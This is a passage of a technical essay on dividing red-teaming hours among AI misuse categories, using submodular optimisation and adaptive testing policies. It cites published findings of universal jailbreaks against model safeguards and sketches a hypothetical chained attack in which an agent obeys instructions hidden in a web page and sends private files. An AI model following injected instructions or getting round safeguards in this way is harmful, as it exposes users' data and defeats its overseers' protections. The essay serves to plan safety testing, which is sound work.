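The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It later took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of cyber testing, often within hours.

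The differences between categories matter for a budget. On the figures for a single model, a team that spent two hours on each category would probably find a universal jailbreak for the less defended kinds of misuse but none for biological misuse. Xander Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. It depends on the testers' skill and prior knowledge. The 10-minute result for the older model, for instance, came from a publicly known vulnerability.

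Testers may work for several hours without success and then find a jailbreak that works almost everywhere. This can happen if their chance of success is constant, as well as if spending adds nothing until it reaches a threshold. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find on average. The testers could have the same chance of success at every moment, or they could have to complete seven steps in order, each taking a random time that averages one hour.

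| | Constant chance | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first hour | 13% | under 0.01% |
| Chance of success in the eighth hour after seven without | 13% | 30% |

If testers have the same chance of success every hour, the expected value of each additional planned hour falls, because they may already have succeeded. If success takes seven steps, the early hours are almost worthless on their own, and returns rise at first. To tell these cases apart, a team would need the times of many separate attempts, including abandoned ones, not just one time per system.

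The institute's report does hint at a threshold. The experts needed over seven hours on the newer model because they had to develop a new, complex attack, which then worked on 89% of the requests. A team that stopped halfway might have found little, although the report doesn't include what the experts had discovered by then.

Records of automated searches have the same gap. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best jailbreak, the model solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards, compared with 84% when it had no jailbreak and nothing was blocked. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with that jailbreak. But the system card gives only the total effort, so readers can't tell whether the last 100,000 hours found anything that the first 100,000 had missed.

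Such fixes also change the curve during testing. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses that outside testers reported, so the testers were then attacking a different system. Fewer findings in a later round could mean that the testers are running out of ideas or that the safeguards have improved. For GPT-5.6, the AI Security Institute expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks even after the repairs.

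### Estimating what the next test will find

A team can estimate its current marginal return from its own records without assuming that returns follow a particular curve. If it has run n tests and has seen f₁ of its findings exactly once, the chance that the next test reveals a new finding is about f₁/n. This method goes back to the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953.

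To see why, suppose each test has a chance q of revealing a certain failure. The chance that the team first sees this failure on test n is q(1 − q)^(n−1), because all the earlier tests have to miss it. The chance of having seen it exactly once after n tests is n·q(1 − q)^(n−1), because any of the n tests could be the one that revealed it. Dividing this by n gives the first expression. That is true for every value of q, so it also holds when both chances are summed over all failures. The team doesn't need to know how many failures exist or how likely each one is.

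Here is an invented example with 200 tests in each of two categories.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that exposed a failure | 60 | 15 |
| Distinct findings | 12 | 10 |
| Findings seen exactly once | 2 | 8 |
| Estimated chance that the next test reveals a new finding | 1% | 4% |

Category A has four times the success rate of B and more findings, but most of its successes are repeats. The next test in B is about four times as likely to reveal something new. If the tests cost the same and the findings are equally serious, the next money should go to B. These estimates are rough because so few findings were seen exactly once, and some findings could remain undiscovered even if that number were zero.

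The estimate also reflects a long tail. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, we expect the team to have broken about 2.4 requests exactly once after 50 rounds. Dividing by 50 gives 0.048 new successes per round, which matches the true return even though the team knows nothing about the two groups.

Software testers already use this idea for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats bugs and other program behaviours like species that a biologist discovers, and estimates the chance of a new discovery from those seen rarely. The method works best if the inputs come from an unchanging source, but many fuzzers learn from inputs that reached new parts of the program. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that standard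 estimators can then substantially underestimate the remaining risk, because the chance of finding a particular bug grows as the fuzzer learns. The same bias is likely to arise when a red team learns from its attempts.

The result also depends on when two failures count as the same finding. If every successful prompt counts as its own finding, almost all findings occur once and the estimated return hardly falls. If the team groups failures very broadly, the return appears to reach zero while important differences remain unexplored. The team should choose a definition before testing and use it in every category.

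### When success rates are not comparable

An attack success rate is the share of requests or scenarios for which an attack achieves its goal. Two rates can differ widely just because researchers counted successes differently. A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of an attack that works on 1% of tries. If researchers count a request as broken when any of 392 tries succeeds, the rate becomes 98%. The chapter also reports that Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to an older model 50 times each without any jailbreak. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests, which is comparable to the rates of sophisticated attacks.

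A single success rate isn't enough to work out the marginal return, even when the number of attempts is known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios on average, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate of 27% could mean that each attempt has a 2.1% chance of success in every scenario, and another 15 attempts would then raise the rate to 47%. It could also mean that the first attempt succeeds in 27% of scenarios and no attempt ever succeeds in the rest, so another 15 would add nothing. OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which helps to distinguish these possibilities.

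Errors by the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can distort the comparison too. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes recognised) · α + (share of failures wrongly counted as successes) · (1 − α).

Suppose the true success rate α is 5% in two categories and the judge recognises 90% of real successes in both. If it wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes in one category and 10% in the other, the measured rates are 6.4% and 14%. A greedy method would favour the second category even though the true rates are equal. Repeated tries make the problem worse. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed tries as successes, a system that never fails would appear to fail within 100 tries on 63% of requests. Testers need to recheck apparent successes before they treat a long tail as real.

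Measured returns also depend on which attacks a team uses and how much access its testers have. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra came from attacker models that had aimed to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI notes that the earlier models' lower scores are expected. A team that reused such a set might conclude that more red-teaming would find little, when only its old attacks had stopped working. The institute's experts who tested GPT-5.6 could see the safety monitor's reasoning and classifications in real time, so the hours they spent are a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

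### What single-category curves leave out

DR-submodularity requires that spending on one category, such as cyber testing, never raises the return on another, such as privacy testing. Even a perfect return curve for each category can't confirm this, because each curve is measured with all other spending held fixed. With 12 categories, there are 66 pairs to check.

Overlap between categories is easier to detect than help from one category to another. A team that labels findings the same way everywhere can count how often two categories reveal the same failure. To measure help, it would have to compare testers who had worked in the first category with similar testers who hadn't, and the published times to a jailbreak include no such comparison. OpenAI says that outside red-teamers who return for several launches build up knowledge and techniques that carry over from one model to the next, which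 is some indirect evidence of help over time. The same could happen between categories within one testing campaign, but none of these measurements shows how large the effect would be.

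## What if returns rise with spending, or one category helps another?

DR-submodularity can fail within a category or between categories. Returns may rise within a category because testers have to build a test environment before they can find anything, which makes ∂²f/∂xᵢ² positive. Work in one category may also raise the returns in another, which makes ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ positive. A team that knows its return curves can recover the 63% guarantee in the first case, but usually not in the second.

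### Nothing for the first 60 hours

Suppose a team has 100 hours to split between two categories. In category A, testers need 60 hours to build a realistic environment, then make one finding per hour. Category B yields 5(1 − e^(−x/20)) findings after x hours. These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below.

At the start, the marginal return is zero for A and 0.25 findings per hour for B, so continuous greedy gives the first slice to B. A's marginal return stays at zero until the team has spent 60 hours there, so B gets every later slice too. The team ends with about 5 findings, although 100 hours in A would have produced 40. Thinner slices don't help, and the loss has no upper limit. If A produced 10 findings per hour after the 60-hour set-up, the team would still end with about 5 out of a possible 400.

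The proof of the 63% guarantee breaks down here because it needs the rate of gain to fall as spending rises.

### Comparing whole blocks

In 2012, Alon, Gamzu and Tennenholtz, in *Optimizing Budget Allocation Among Channels and Influencers*, proposed a rule that looks further ahead. For each category and each number of hours k that the team can still afford, the rule calculates the average return on the whole block:

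(value after adding k hours − value now) / k.

The team buys the block with the highest average and repeats the calculation with the remaining hours. With 100 hours available, the best block in A is the full 100 hours, which averages 0.40 findings per hour. The best block in B is a single hour, which yields 0.24 findings. The team therefore puts all 100 hours into A, which is the optimal allocation.

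It can still go wrong if the budget is a little smaller.

| Budget | Slice by slice | Block rule | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 75 hours | 4.9 | 4.9 | 15 |
| 100 hours | 5.0 | 40 | 40 |

With 75 hours, the best block in A averages only 0.20 findings per hour, so the rule assigns the first hour to B. That leaves 74 hours, and the best average for A falls to 0.19. Each further hour spent on B lowers that average again, so the team never works on A.

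Alon and his co-authors solve this with their full method, which lists every allocation that funds at most three categories, completes each one with the block rule, and keeps the best result. It guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum even if the chance of success rises from one try to the next. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more for whole units.

### Why blocks restore the guarantee

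Soma and colleagues identified the property that makes the method work. A function is lattice submodular if, for any two allocations x and y,

f(x) + f(y) ≥ f(x ∨ y) + f(x ∧ y),

where x ∨ y takes the larger of the two amounts in every category and x ∧ y takes the smaller. If x and y differ in only one category, then x ∨ y and x ∧ y are just x and y again, so the two sides are equal whatever the curve looks like. The condition therefore limits how categories affect each other but allows any shape of return within a category.

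Raising every category in the current allocation to at least its level in the best allocation would close the gap in value between the two. By lattice submodularity, the gains from raising each category separately add up to at least the gain from raising them all together. These top-ups need at most B hours in total, so at least one of them has an average return per hour of at least the gap divided by B. That top-up is one of the block rule's options, so any block of k hours the rule selects closes at least k/B of the gap. The rest of the proof is the same as for ordinary greedy selection.

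The argument fails if the best block doesn't fit into the remaining budget, as happens with 75 hours, so the method needs the starting points. One of them matches the optimum in its three most valuable categories, and a block that later doesn't fit can be worth at most a third of what those three contribute. Losing that third leaves 67% of their contribution, which is still above 63%. If the starting points matched only two categories, the loss could be half, and the guarantee would fail.

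### The cost of certainty

All these starting points make the full method slow. Soma and colleagues, who extended it to units with different costs, report that the number of evaluations of f grows as B⁵n⁴, where B is the number of budget units and n the number of categories. For 100 one-hour units and 12 categories, this is about 200 trillion evaluations, ignoring constant factors. Planning in ten-hour units reduces it to about 2 billion. In 2014, Soma and colleagues knew of no implementation of the method.

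A version that needs fewer evaluations runs the block rule once, compares the result with putting as much as possible into each single category, and keeps the best. The block rule's result and the first block that didn't fit are together worth at least 63% of the optimum, so one of them must be worth at least half of that, which gives a guarantee of about 32%. This version takes on the order of B²n² evaluations, or about 1.4 million in the same case. With 75 hours, the comparison shows that A alone is worth 15, so the team gets the best allocation.

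If the chance of success never rises from one unit to the next and all units cost the same, the best block is always a single unit, and the method becomes ordinary greedy selection. This reaches at least 63% of the optimum with about B × n evaluations of the objective. Soma and colleagues used it to divide 1,000 units among 200,000 options in 3.4 seconds. Allowing for rising returns takes much more computation, so a team should do it only for categories where it has a reason to expect them.

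Soma and Yoshida describe a much faster block method for units of equal cost, with a running time that grows only with the logarithm of the budget. It starts with a high threshold for average return, funds blocks that meet it, and then lowers the threshold in small steps. They state a guarantee of almost 63%, but the 75-hour example contradicts this. The first hour of B meets the threshold before any block of A does, and the 75-hour block of A then no longer fits in the budget. The method ends with about 5 findings out of a possible 15. A team that uses it should at least compare the result with funding each category alone.

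### An exact answer when categories are separate

If the categories don't affect each other, the total value is f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), and dynamic programming finds the best whole-unit allocation for curves of any shape. Let Vᵢ(b) be the highest value that the first i categories can produce with b units. Then

Vᵢ(b) = max [fᵢ(k) + Vᵢ₋₁(b − k)], with the maximum over k = 0, 1, …, b,

and V₀(b) = 0. The formula tries every possible amount k for category i and gives the remaining units to the earlier categories, whose best division is already in the table. With 12 categories and 100 hours, filling in the table takes about 62,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly.

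The method relies on Vᵢ₋₁ depending only on how many hours are left. If categories overlap, the value of an hour in category i also depends on how the team divided the other hours, and the table would need a separate entry for each division.

A special case is a category where value comes in jumps, such as when a team has to hire another specialist before it can do more. Zhang, Vorobeychik and Procaccia (2017), in *Multi-Channel Marketing with Budget Complementarities*, treat this as a multiple-choice knapsack problem. The planner picks at most one spending level for each category, and the total cost has to fit the budget. They assume nobody knows exactly where the jumps are, and a planner can only narrow each one to an interval by running a simulation.

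To be safe, the planner budgets for the upper end of every interval. This can lose half of the value. Suppose two equally valuable categories need 49 and 51 hours, and the team has 100. If it only knows that 49.5 and 51.5 hours are enough, it can't budget for both, so it funds one. This can happen however narrow the intervals are, unless the team knows the exact numbers. Zhang and his co-authors prove that, with n categories, the loss is never more than half if each interval is at most 1/n as wide as the smallest amount that the planner budgets for any jump. With 12 categories and a smallest amount of 24 hours, each interval could be at most two hours wide.

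### Knowing the curve in advance

All these methods use values of f for allocations the team has not tried. The block rule selects A only because its inputs include what 100 hours there will produce, and a testing team would often have to spend those hours to find out.

A team that is uncertain about A can use its expected curve. Suppose A behaves as described with probability q and otherwise yields nothing. Spending everything on A then produces 40q findings on average, compared with about 5 for B. A is better on average if q is above about 12%, although the team will most likely find nothing when q is that low. A team that can't accept this risk is maximising something other than expected findings, and should define f to reflect that.

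Early results don't necessarily show which category to fund. Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, point out that an option that produces nothing for the first half of the available time looks like a worthless one until it is too late. If 12 categories look alike and only one will start to produce findings after 60 hours, a team with 100 hours can reach that point in only one category, so it has a one-in-twelve chance of picking the right one.

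Blum and Ravichandran's main result concerns a milder case, in which the number of findings per hour rises with the time spent in a category, but in ever smaller steps. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours and 100 categories. The rate of findings rises at the same steady pace in every category for the first 100 hours. It then levels off in 99 of them and keeps rising in the last. If the team knew this in advance, it would reach the optimum by spending all its time in the category that keeps rising. But it has to spend more than 100 hours in a category to tell which type it is, so it can check fewer than ten. Blum and Ravichandran prove that no strategy can guarantee more than 3/√k of the optimum for k categories, which is 30% here. The bound is weak for small numbers of categories. For 12, it only rules out guarantees above 87%.

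The guarantee improves if the rate rises early. In *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025) assume that after a share s of the available time, every category has reached at least s^β of its final rate. With β = 1, the rate may rise in a straight line, as above. With β = ½, every category reaches at least half of its final rate in a quarter of the time, and the best guarantee falls with the cube root of k instead of the square root. They also show how to set their method's parameter using complete curves from similar earlier tasks, such as training runs of machine-learning models. A testing team could do the same with records from earlier systems if it logged its findings hour by hour and the new system's curves resemble the old ones.

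### When the parts are worth nothing alone

Some failures need two weaknesses at once. An AI agent might follow instructions hidden in a web page, and it might also send private files without asking for confirmation. Suppose that each weakness is minor by itself, but an attacker who combines them can steal data. If different categories cover the two weaknesses, the chance of discovering the whole chain is

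f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) · g₂(x₂),

where gᵢ is the chance of finding the weakness in category i, and gᵢ(0) = 0. The marginal return for category 1 is g₁′(x₁) · g₂(x₂), which is zero as long as category 2 has received nothing. The same is true the other way round. At the start, all marginal returns are therefore zero, and continuous greedy has no reason to fund either category. If any third category offers even a tiny return, it gets the first slice, and then all the others.

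Suppose each gᵢ(x) is 1 − e^(−x/20) and the team has 40 hours. Spending 20 hours on each category gives a 40% chance of finding the chain, while spending all 40 on one gives no chance. Adding hours in blocks doesn't help, because a block of any size in one category adds nothing without hours in the other. Alon and his co-authors' full method would find the even split, since its starting points include every way to allocate hours to two categories, but its guarantee no longer applies.

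A team that knows about the chain has two ways around the problem. If the chain is the only thing that matters, the team can maximise ln f = ln g₁ + ln g₂ instead of f. This sum is concave if g₁ and g₂ are, so a convex solver finds the exact answer. This doesn't work for a total over several chains, because the logarithm of a sum can't be split into separate logarithms in this way.

The team can also merge the two categories into one and divide the merged category's hours between them in the best way. In the example, splitting x hours equally gives a (1 − e^(−x/40))² chance of finding the chain. The return on each extra hour rises for the first 28 hours and falls afterwards. The block with the highest average return is about 50 hours long and gives a 51% chance of finding the chain. Merging turns help between categories into rising returns within one, so the block rule and dynamic programming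 apply again. Merging becomes impractical if many chains share the same categories, since the team would have to merge nearly everything.

### Measuring how far a function is from submodular

Complementarity is rarely as extreme as in the product example, because most categories also produce findings of their own. Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced a measure for such intermediate cases in 2011. The submodularity ratio γ is the largest number for which

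Σ [f(S with e) − f(S)] ≥ γ · [f(S with all of T) − f(S)]

holds for all selections S and T, where the sum runs over the items e in T that are not in S. It compares what the items add one at a time with what they add together. For a monotone function, γ lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the function is submodular. Explained variance, the goal in benchmark selection that isn't submodular, is one of the objectives for which Das and Kempe used it.

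Suppose a budget covers two of four suites. Suites U and V reveal three failures each, with no overlap. Suites P and Q reveal two each, but testers who run both can also construct four chained failures, for a total of eight. Run separately, P and Q reveal 2 + 2 = 4 failures, half as many as when both are run, so γ = ½. Greedy selection picks U and V and finds six failures, 75% of the best possible eight.

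Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the optimal value. When the function is submodular, each of the K picks closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap to the optimum. Without submodularity, the items' separate gains may add up to only γ times their joint gain, so each pick is guaranteed to close only γ/K of the gap.

| γ | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| ½ | 39% |
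| ¼ | 22% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0 | 0% |

Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, improve this guarantee by combining γ with a generalised form of the curvature c. The guarantee becomes (1 − e^(−cγ))/c, and they construct functions on which the greedy algorithm achieves exactly this fraction of the optimum. With γ = ½ and c = ½, the guarantee is 44%, compared with 39% using γ alone. If γ = 0, it is zero whatever the curvature.

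The same formula holds for divisible budgets, and an AI model wrote the proof. Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, gave GPT-5 several unproved conjectures about submodular functions, together with the papers that had inspired them. For continuous greedy, GPT-5 adapted the original analysis and obtained

f(x_K) ≥ (1 − e^(−αγ)) · f(x*) − L/(2K).

Feldman and Karbasi found only minor errors in the argument. Here α is again the quality of the plan chosen at each step, so mistakes in estimating returns weaken the guarantee, help between categories weakens it too, and the two effects compound. If α and γ are both ½, the guarantee falls to 22%.

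Kuhnle, Smith and colleagues (2018) define γ for whole units of spending in *Fast Maximization of Non-Submodular, Monotonic Functions on the Integer Lattice* by adding up the gains from single units. In the product example, a first unit in either category adds nothing, while one unit in each adds something, so γ = 0. In the 60-hour example, γ is also 0, because a first hour in A adds nothing and 100 hours add 40 findings. The ratio gives no guarantee there, although the block methods still guarantee 63%. A team can't tell from a low γ alone whether returns rise within a category or categories help each other, and it has to know which before it can choose a remedy.

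Kuhnle and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the diminishing-return ratio, and prove that γ is never below it. If earlier spending at most doubles the return on a unit, this ratio is at least ½, so the guarantee is at least 39%. If earlier spending at most triples the return, the guarantee is at least 28%. Testers may find it easier to estimate this limit than to think about every combination of categories.

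### When only the total effort counts

Alon and his co-authors also studied a model in which the chance of success depends on the target instead of the source. In testing terms, each failure t has its own list of probabilities pₜ₁, pₜ₂, and so on. If Bₜ units of effort reach the failure from any of the categories that can expose it, the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − pₜ₁)(1 − pₜ₂) … (1 − pₜ_Bₜ).

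If these probabilities rise, each category makes the next one more effective. Suppose exposing a failure takes exactly two units of effort, each category can receive only one unit, and each failure can be exposed only by a particular pair of categories. If we draw the categories as dots and the failures as lines between them, choosing the best k categories means choosing the k dots with the most lines between them. This is the densest k-subgraph problem. When Alon and colleagues wrote, the best known algorithm for n dots guaranteed only about 1/n^(1/4) of the optimum.

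Their formal hardness result uses an even more demanding case, in which a failure appears only if the whole budget goes to categories that can expose it. They show that for some ε > 0, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 1/B^ε of the optimum. With ε = 0.1, for example, and ignoring constant factors, the limit would be 63% for a budget of 100 units and 40% for 10,000. Unlike the 63% limit for submodular functions, this one keeps falling as the budget grows. The result depends on the unproven assumption that no efficient algorithm can identify most heavily constrained random logical formulas as unsatisfiable without ever misclassifying a satisfiable one.

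The problem is so hard because each category has a limit. If a category can receive any number of units, a failure that needs two can get both from the same category. For this easier version, Alon and colleagues give an algorithm that groups failures by the effort they need (one unit, two to three, four to seven, and so on). It solves an ordinary coverage problem for each group, buying units in bundles of a suitable size, and then uses the plan for the most valuable group. The guaranteed share of the best possible result falls with the logarithm of the budget. With the constants in the proof, that share is only about 2% for 100 units, so the algorithm is useful mainly for showing that the two versions differ in difficulty.

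None of this is an obstacle when a team is choosing among a dozen suites that it can run only once each, because a computer can check every selection. But the team would need to know the value of every selection, which depends on how much its suites reveal together.

### Shared tools, chained failures and transferable methods

Tools are the easiest of these cases to plan for. If a tool serves only one category, the hours spent building it are set-up time for that category, and the block methods apply. If it serves several, those hours raise the returns in all of them. The team can then find the best allocation with the tool and the best without it, and compare the two. With three possible tools, the team would solve eight ordinary allocation problems, one for each combination of tools.

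In the earlier example with 40, 30 and 20 hidden failures, the best division of 100 hours yields 70.8 findings. Suppose a tool takes 30 hours to build, and each hour of testing after that does the work of two.

| Total budget | Best result without the tool | Best result with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 44.9 | 29.2 |
| 100 hours | 70.8 | 79.2 |

The tool is worth building if the budget is 100 hours, but not if it is 40. Continuous greedy would never allocate time to it, because the first hour of programming yields no findings.

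Chained failures are harder, because a team often doesn't know which weaknesses combine until it has found them. If a combination is plausible in advance, such as hidden instructions and careless handling of files, the team can merge those categories or assign both to the same testers. Otherwise, the problem is closer to the target-side model, and no general method offers a useful guarantee.

Transferable methods can lower or raise returns in other categories, depending on what the team counts. Suppose testers discover a universal jailbreak during cyber testing. If the team counts it as one finding wherever it works, there is less left to find in biological testing, and returns diminish as the theory requires. If the team counts it once for each category where it works, the cyber work has made biological testing more productive. If the jailbreak cuts the time needed to break the biological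 safeguards from seven hours to one, the return on an hour of biological testing could be seven times higher, which allows γ to be as low as 1/7 and the guarantee as low as 13%. An allocation also specifies how much each category receives but not the order of the work, although a method is more useful the earlier testers find it.

There is little evidence on how common these effects are in red-teaming. The published times to a jailbreak and OpenAI's remark about returning testers are consistent with set-up costs and transferable methods, but they don't measure either. γ is therefore plausibly well below 1 for some red-teaming programmes, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

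A team could get a rough idea of γ by giving similar groups of testers different assignments. Suppose one group works only on category 1 and makes six findings, and another works only on category 2 and makes four. A third group works on both categories, spending as many hours on each as the first two groups did, and makes 16 findings. The first two groups made 10 findings in total, so γ can't be higher than 10/16, or about 0.63. It could be much lower, because γ depends on the worst combination of categories and spending levels, and the team has measured only one combination.

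## What changes when spending can follow the results?

A team that divides its hours before it starts can't act on what it finds. If two days of cyber testing turn up nothing, a fixed allocation may still require a third, while a policy, which can depend on the results so far, can move the testers elsewhere. A fixed allocation is a policy that ignores the results, so the best policy is at least as good as the best fixed allocation and may be far better.

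The 63% guarantee compares continuous greedy only with the best fixed allocation. A team that can adjust its spending as results arrive should compare itself with the best policy, which is much harder to find. A fixed allocation of 20 tests among ten categories is a list of ten numbers, while a policy for 20 tests with two possible outcomes each must specify the next test after more than a million different sequences of results.

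### Expected gains that never rise

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the idea of diminishing returns to policies. Let ψ be the record of which tests the team has run and what each one showed. The expected gain of a further test e is

Δ(e | ψ) = E[value with e − value without e | ψ],

where the average takes account of everything in the record. The value is adaptive submodular if

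Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more. This means that no result can make another test more promising than it was before. The value is adaptive monotone if the expected gain is never negative.

The adaptive greedy policy runs the test with the highest expected gain, uses the result to recalculate the gains, and repeats. If the tests differ in cost, it chooses the test with the highest expected gain per unit of cost. When both conditions hold and tests cost the same, the policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best policy that runs the same number of tests.

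The proof follows the one for ordinary greedy selection, but uses the best policy's K tests instead of the best K items. None of these tests has a higher expected gain when the policy reaches it than it has now, so running the test with the highest current expected gain closes, on average, at least 1/K of the gap to the best policy.

The expected gains depend on what the team believed before testing, so those beliefs can determine whether the tests satisfy the condition. Wrong beliefs also weaken the guarantee. If the team's probability for every complete combination of outcomes is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one, the guarantee falls from 63% to 49%.

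### How much can a fixed plan lose?

Even when tests are independent, an adaptive policy can avoid wasting them on failures already found. Suppose ten categories each hide one failure, every test has a 10% chance of exposing the failure in its category, and the team can run 100 tests. The best fixed allocation runs ten tests in each category and finds 6.5 failures on average. A policy that leaves each category as soon as its failure is found averages 8.8.

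The adaptivity gap is the largest possible ratio between the value of the best policy and that of the best fixed plan. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) proves that the gap is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if the value is monotone and submodular and the test results are independent. The best fixed plan then achieves at least 63% of the best policy's value. In the example the ratio is 1.35, and it approaches 1.58 in larger versions of the problem.

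The best policy runs each test with some probability, averaged over all possible results. A fixed plan can include each test with the same probability but choose the tests independently of one another. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh derive this limit by showing that such a plan loses at most 37% of the policy's value. Their argument requires each test's result to be unrelated to the policy's reasons for choosing that test, so the results of different tests have to be independent.

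They also adapt continuous greedy to uncertain results. The adapted version simulates possible outcomes to estimate the expected gain of each test, adds a small share of the best feasible set of tests, and repeats. The final selection achieves 63% of the value of the best adaptive policy, apart from a small error that more computation can reduce. This is better than the 40% that would remain after losing 37% for using continuous greedy and another 37% for not adapting. If test results are independent, a team that can't revise its plan therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as one that follows the adaptive greedy policy.

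Continuous greedy can also be the planning step of an adaptive method. *Submodular Stochastic Probing on Matroids* (Adamczyk, Sviridenko and Ward, 2014) studies problems in which the prober must accept every success, with limits on both probes and successes. A testing team faces something similar if its engineers have to follow up every confirmed failure and can handle only so many. The method uses continuous greedy to get a fraction for each test, then runs one test at a time and revises the remaining fractions after each result. With one matroid constraint on the tests and another on the follow-up work, it guarantees at least 21% of the best policy's value if the tests succeed or fail independently.

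Adapting is worth much more if the team can keep the budget it doesn't spend. Suppose a team needs to find one serious failure, which is worth 100 hours of work, and each test takes 9.5 hours and has a 10% chance of exposing one. The best fixed plan is to run a single test, for an expected profit of half an hour. A second test would add nine hours of expected value for 9.5 hours of work. A team that tests until it finds a failure needs ten tests on average, so its expected profit is five hours, ten times as much. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh use a similar example to show that the ratio of the best adaptive result to the best fixed one has no upper limit when additional spending can lower the value.

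### Ten safeguards

Independence between test results is a poor assumption for red-teaming, where testers can often use one result to decide what to try next. As an invented example, suppose a team can run 20 tests on a system with ten safeguards, each with an independent 0.1 probability of being weak. A test of a weak safeguard yields a new finding half the time, and a test of a sound one never does.

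Before any results are in, each test has an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 findings. Every fixed allocation of the 20 tests therefore has an expected total of one finding, whether it runs two tests on each safeguard or all 20 on one. Continuous greedy matches the best fixed allocation, as does any other fixed allocation that spends the whole budget.

Now suppose the team tests the safeguards in turn and stays with the first one that yields a hit. The hit proves that the safeguard is weak, so the expected gain of the next test there rises from 0.05 to 0.5. This increase violates adaptive submodularity. If the first hit comes on test t, the team expects 1 + (20 − t)/2 findings in total. Weighting these totals by the chance of each t gives 3.9 findings, almost four times as many as any fixed allocation. The ratio can exceed 1.58 by this much because two tests of the same safeguard aren't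 independent.

The team still has a 46% chance of finding nothing, the same as with two tests on each safeguard, because the policy only improves how the team uses the tests that remain after a first hit. Block methods are meant for rising returns that a team knows about in advance. They wouldn't help here, because nobody knows beforehand which safeguard will reward further work.

Nor does the team have to reconsider after every test to get most of the benefit.

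| When the team looks at the results | Expected findings |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 |
| Once, after 10 tests | 2.7 |
| After every 5 tests | 3.3 |
| After every test | 3.9 |

*The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021) reports a similar pattern for the related problem of reaching a target value at the lowest expected cost. In its experiments, the first few rounds of adaptation improved results sharply, and six or seven rounds were nearly as good as adapting after every step.

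*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) uses the adaptive submodularity ratio to measure how far a problem is from satisfying the condition. The ratio compares the sum of what each test in a policy would add on its own, given the results so far, with what the whole policy would add. In the example, 20 tests at 0.05 each add up to 1, while the whole policy adds 3.9, so the ratio is at most 0.26. A low ratio gives a weak guarantee, but the adaptive greedy policy can still do well. Here, it tests the safeguards in turn and stays with the first one that produces a hit, which is the best possible policy.

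### Counting weaknesses instead of findings

The same tests have diminishing returns if the team counts only how many weak safeguards it has detected. Once a test detects a weak safeguard, further tests of that safeguard add nothing. If a test finds no weakness, the chance that the safeguard is weak falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the expected gain of testing it again falls from 0.05 to 0.026. No result can raise the expected gain of any test, so this count is adaptive submodular and the 63% guarantee for adaptive greedy applies.

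Adapting also becomes almost useless. Testing each safeguard twice detects 0.750 weaknesses on average, compared with 0.757 for the best adaptive policy. The policy's only advantage is that it doesn't retest safeguards already found to be weak.

Even a little credit for repeated findings is enough to break the condition. Suppose a second finding on the same safeguard counts for a share w of the first. After a hit, the next test has an expected gain of 0.5w, which exceeds the original 0.05 if w is above 0.1. After one miss, the expected gain is only 0.026, so a hit on the next test would raise it if w is above 0.053. Each further miss lowers this threshold.

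The right count depends on how the developers will use the results. If they will replace any safeguard that fails, they only need to know which ones are weak, so a fixed allocation is good enough. If they need many different failures to understand and repair a weakness, the extra findings are valuable, and the team needs an adaptive policy even though using one means losing the guarantee.

### Tests that only show where to look

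Some work produces no findings but shows the team where to look for them. For example, a day spent reading records of past incidents might identify which category of testing deserves attention. Suppose exactly one of 12 categories contains a serious failure, any test in that category exposes it, and the team can afford two tests. The team can replace one test with a diagnostic that costs the same and reveals which category contains the failure.

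The best policy runs the diagnostic first and then tests the category it identifies, which always exposes the failure. The adaptive greedy policy never runs the diagnostic, because the diagnostic's immediate gain is zero while a direct test has a one-in-twelve chance of finding the failure. The greedy policy instead tests two categories and finds the failure 17% of the time. The best fixed plan does no better. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh use a similar example to show that without independence, the adaptivity gap grows in proportion to the number of options.

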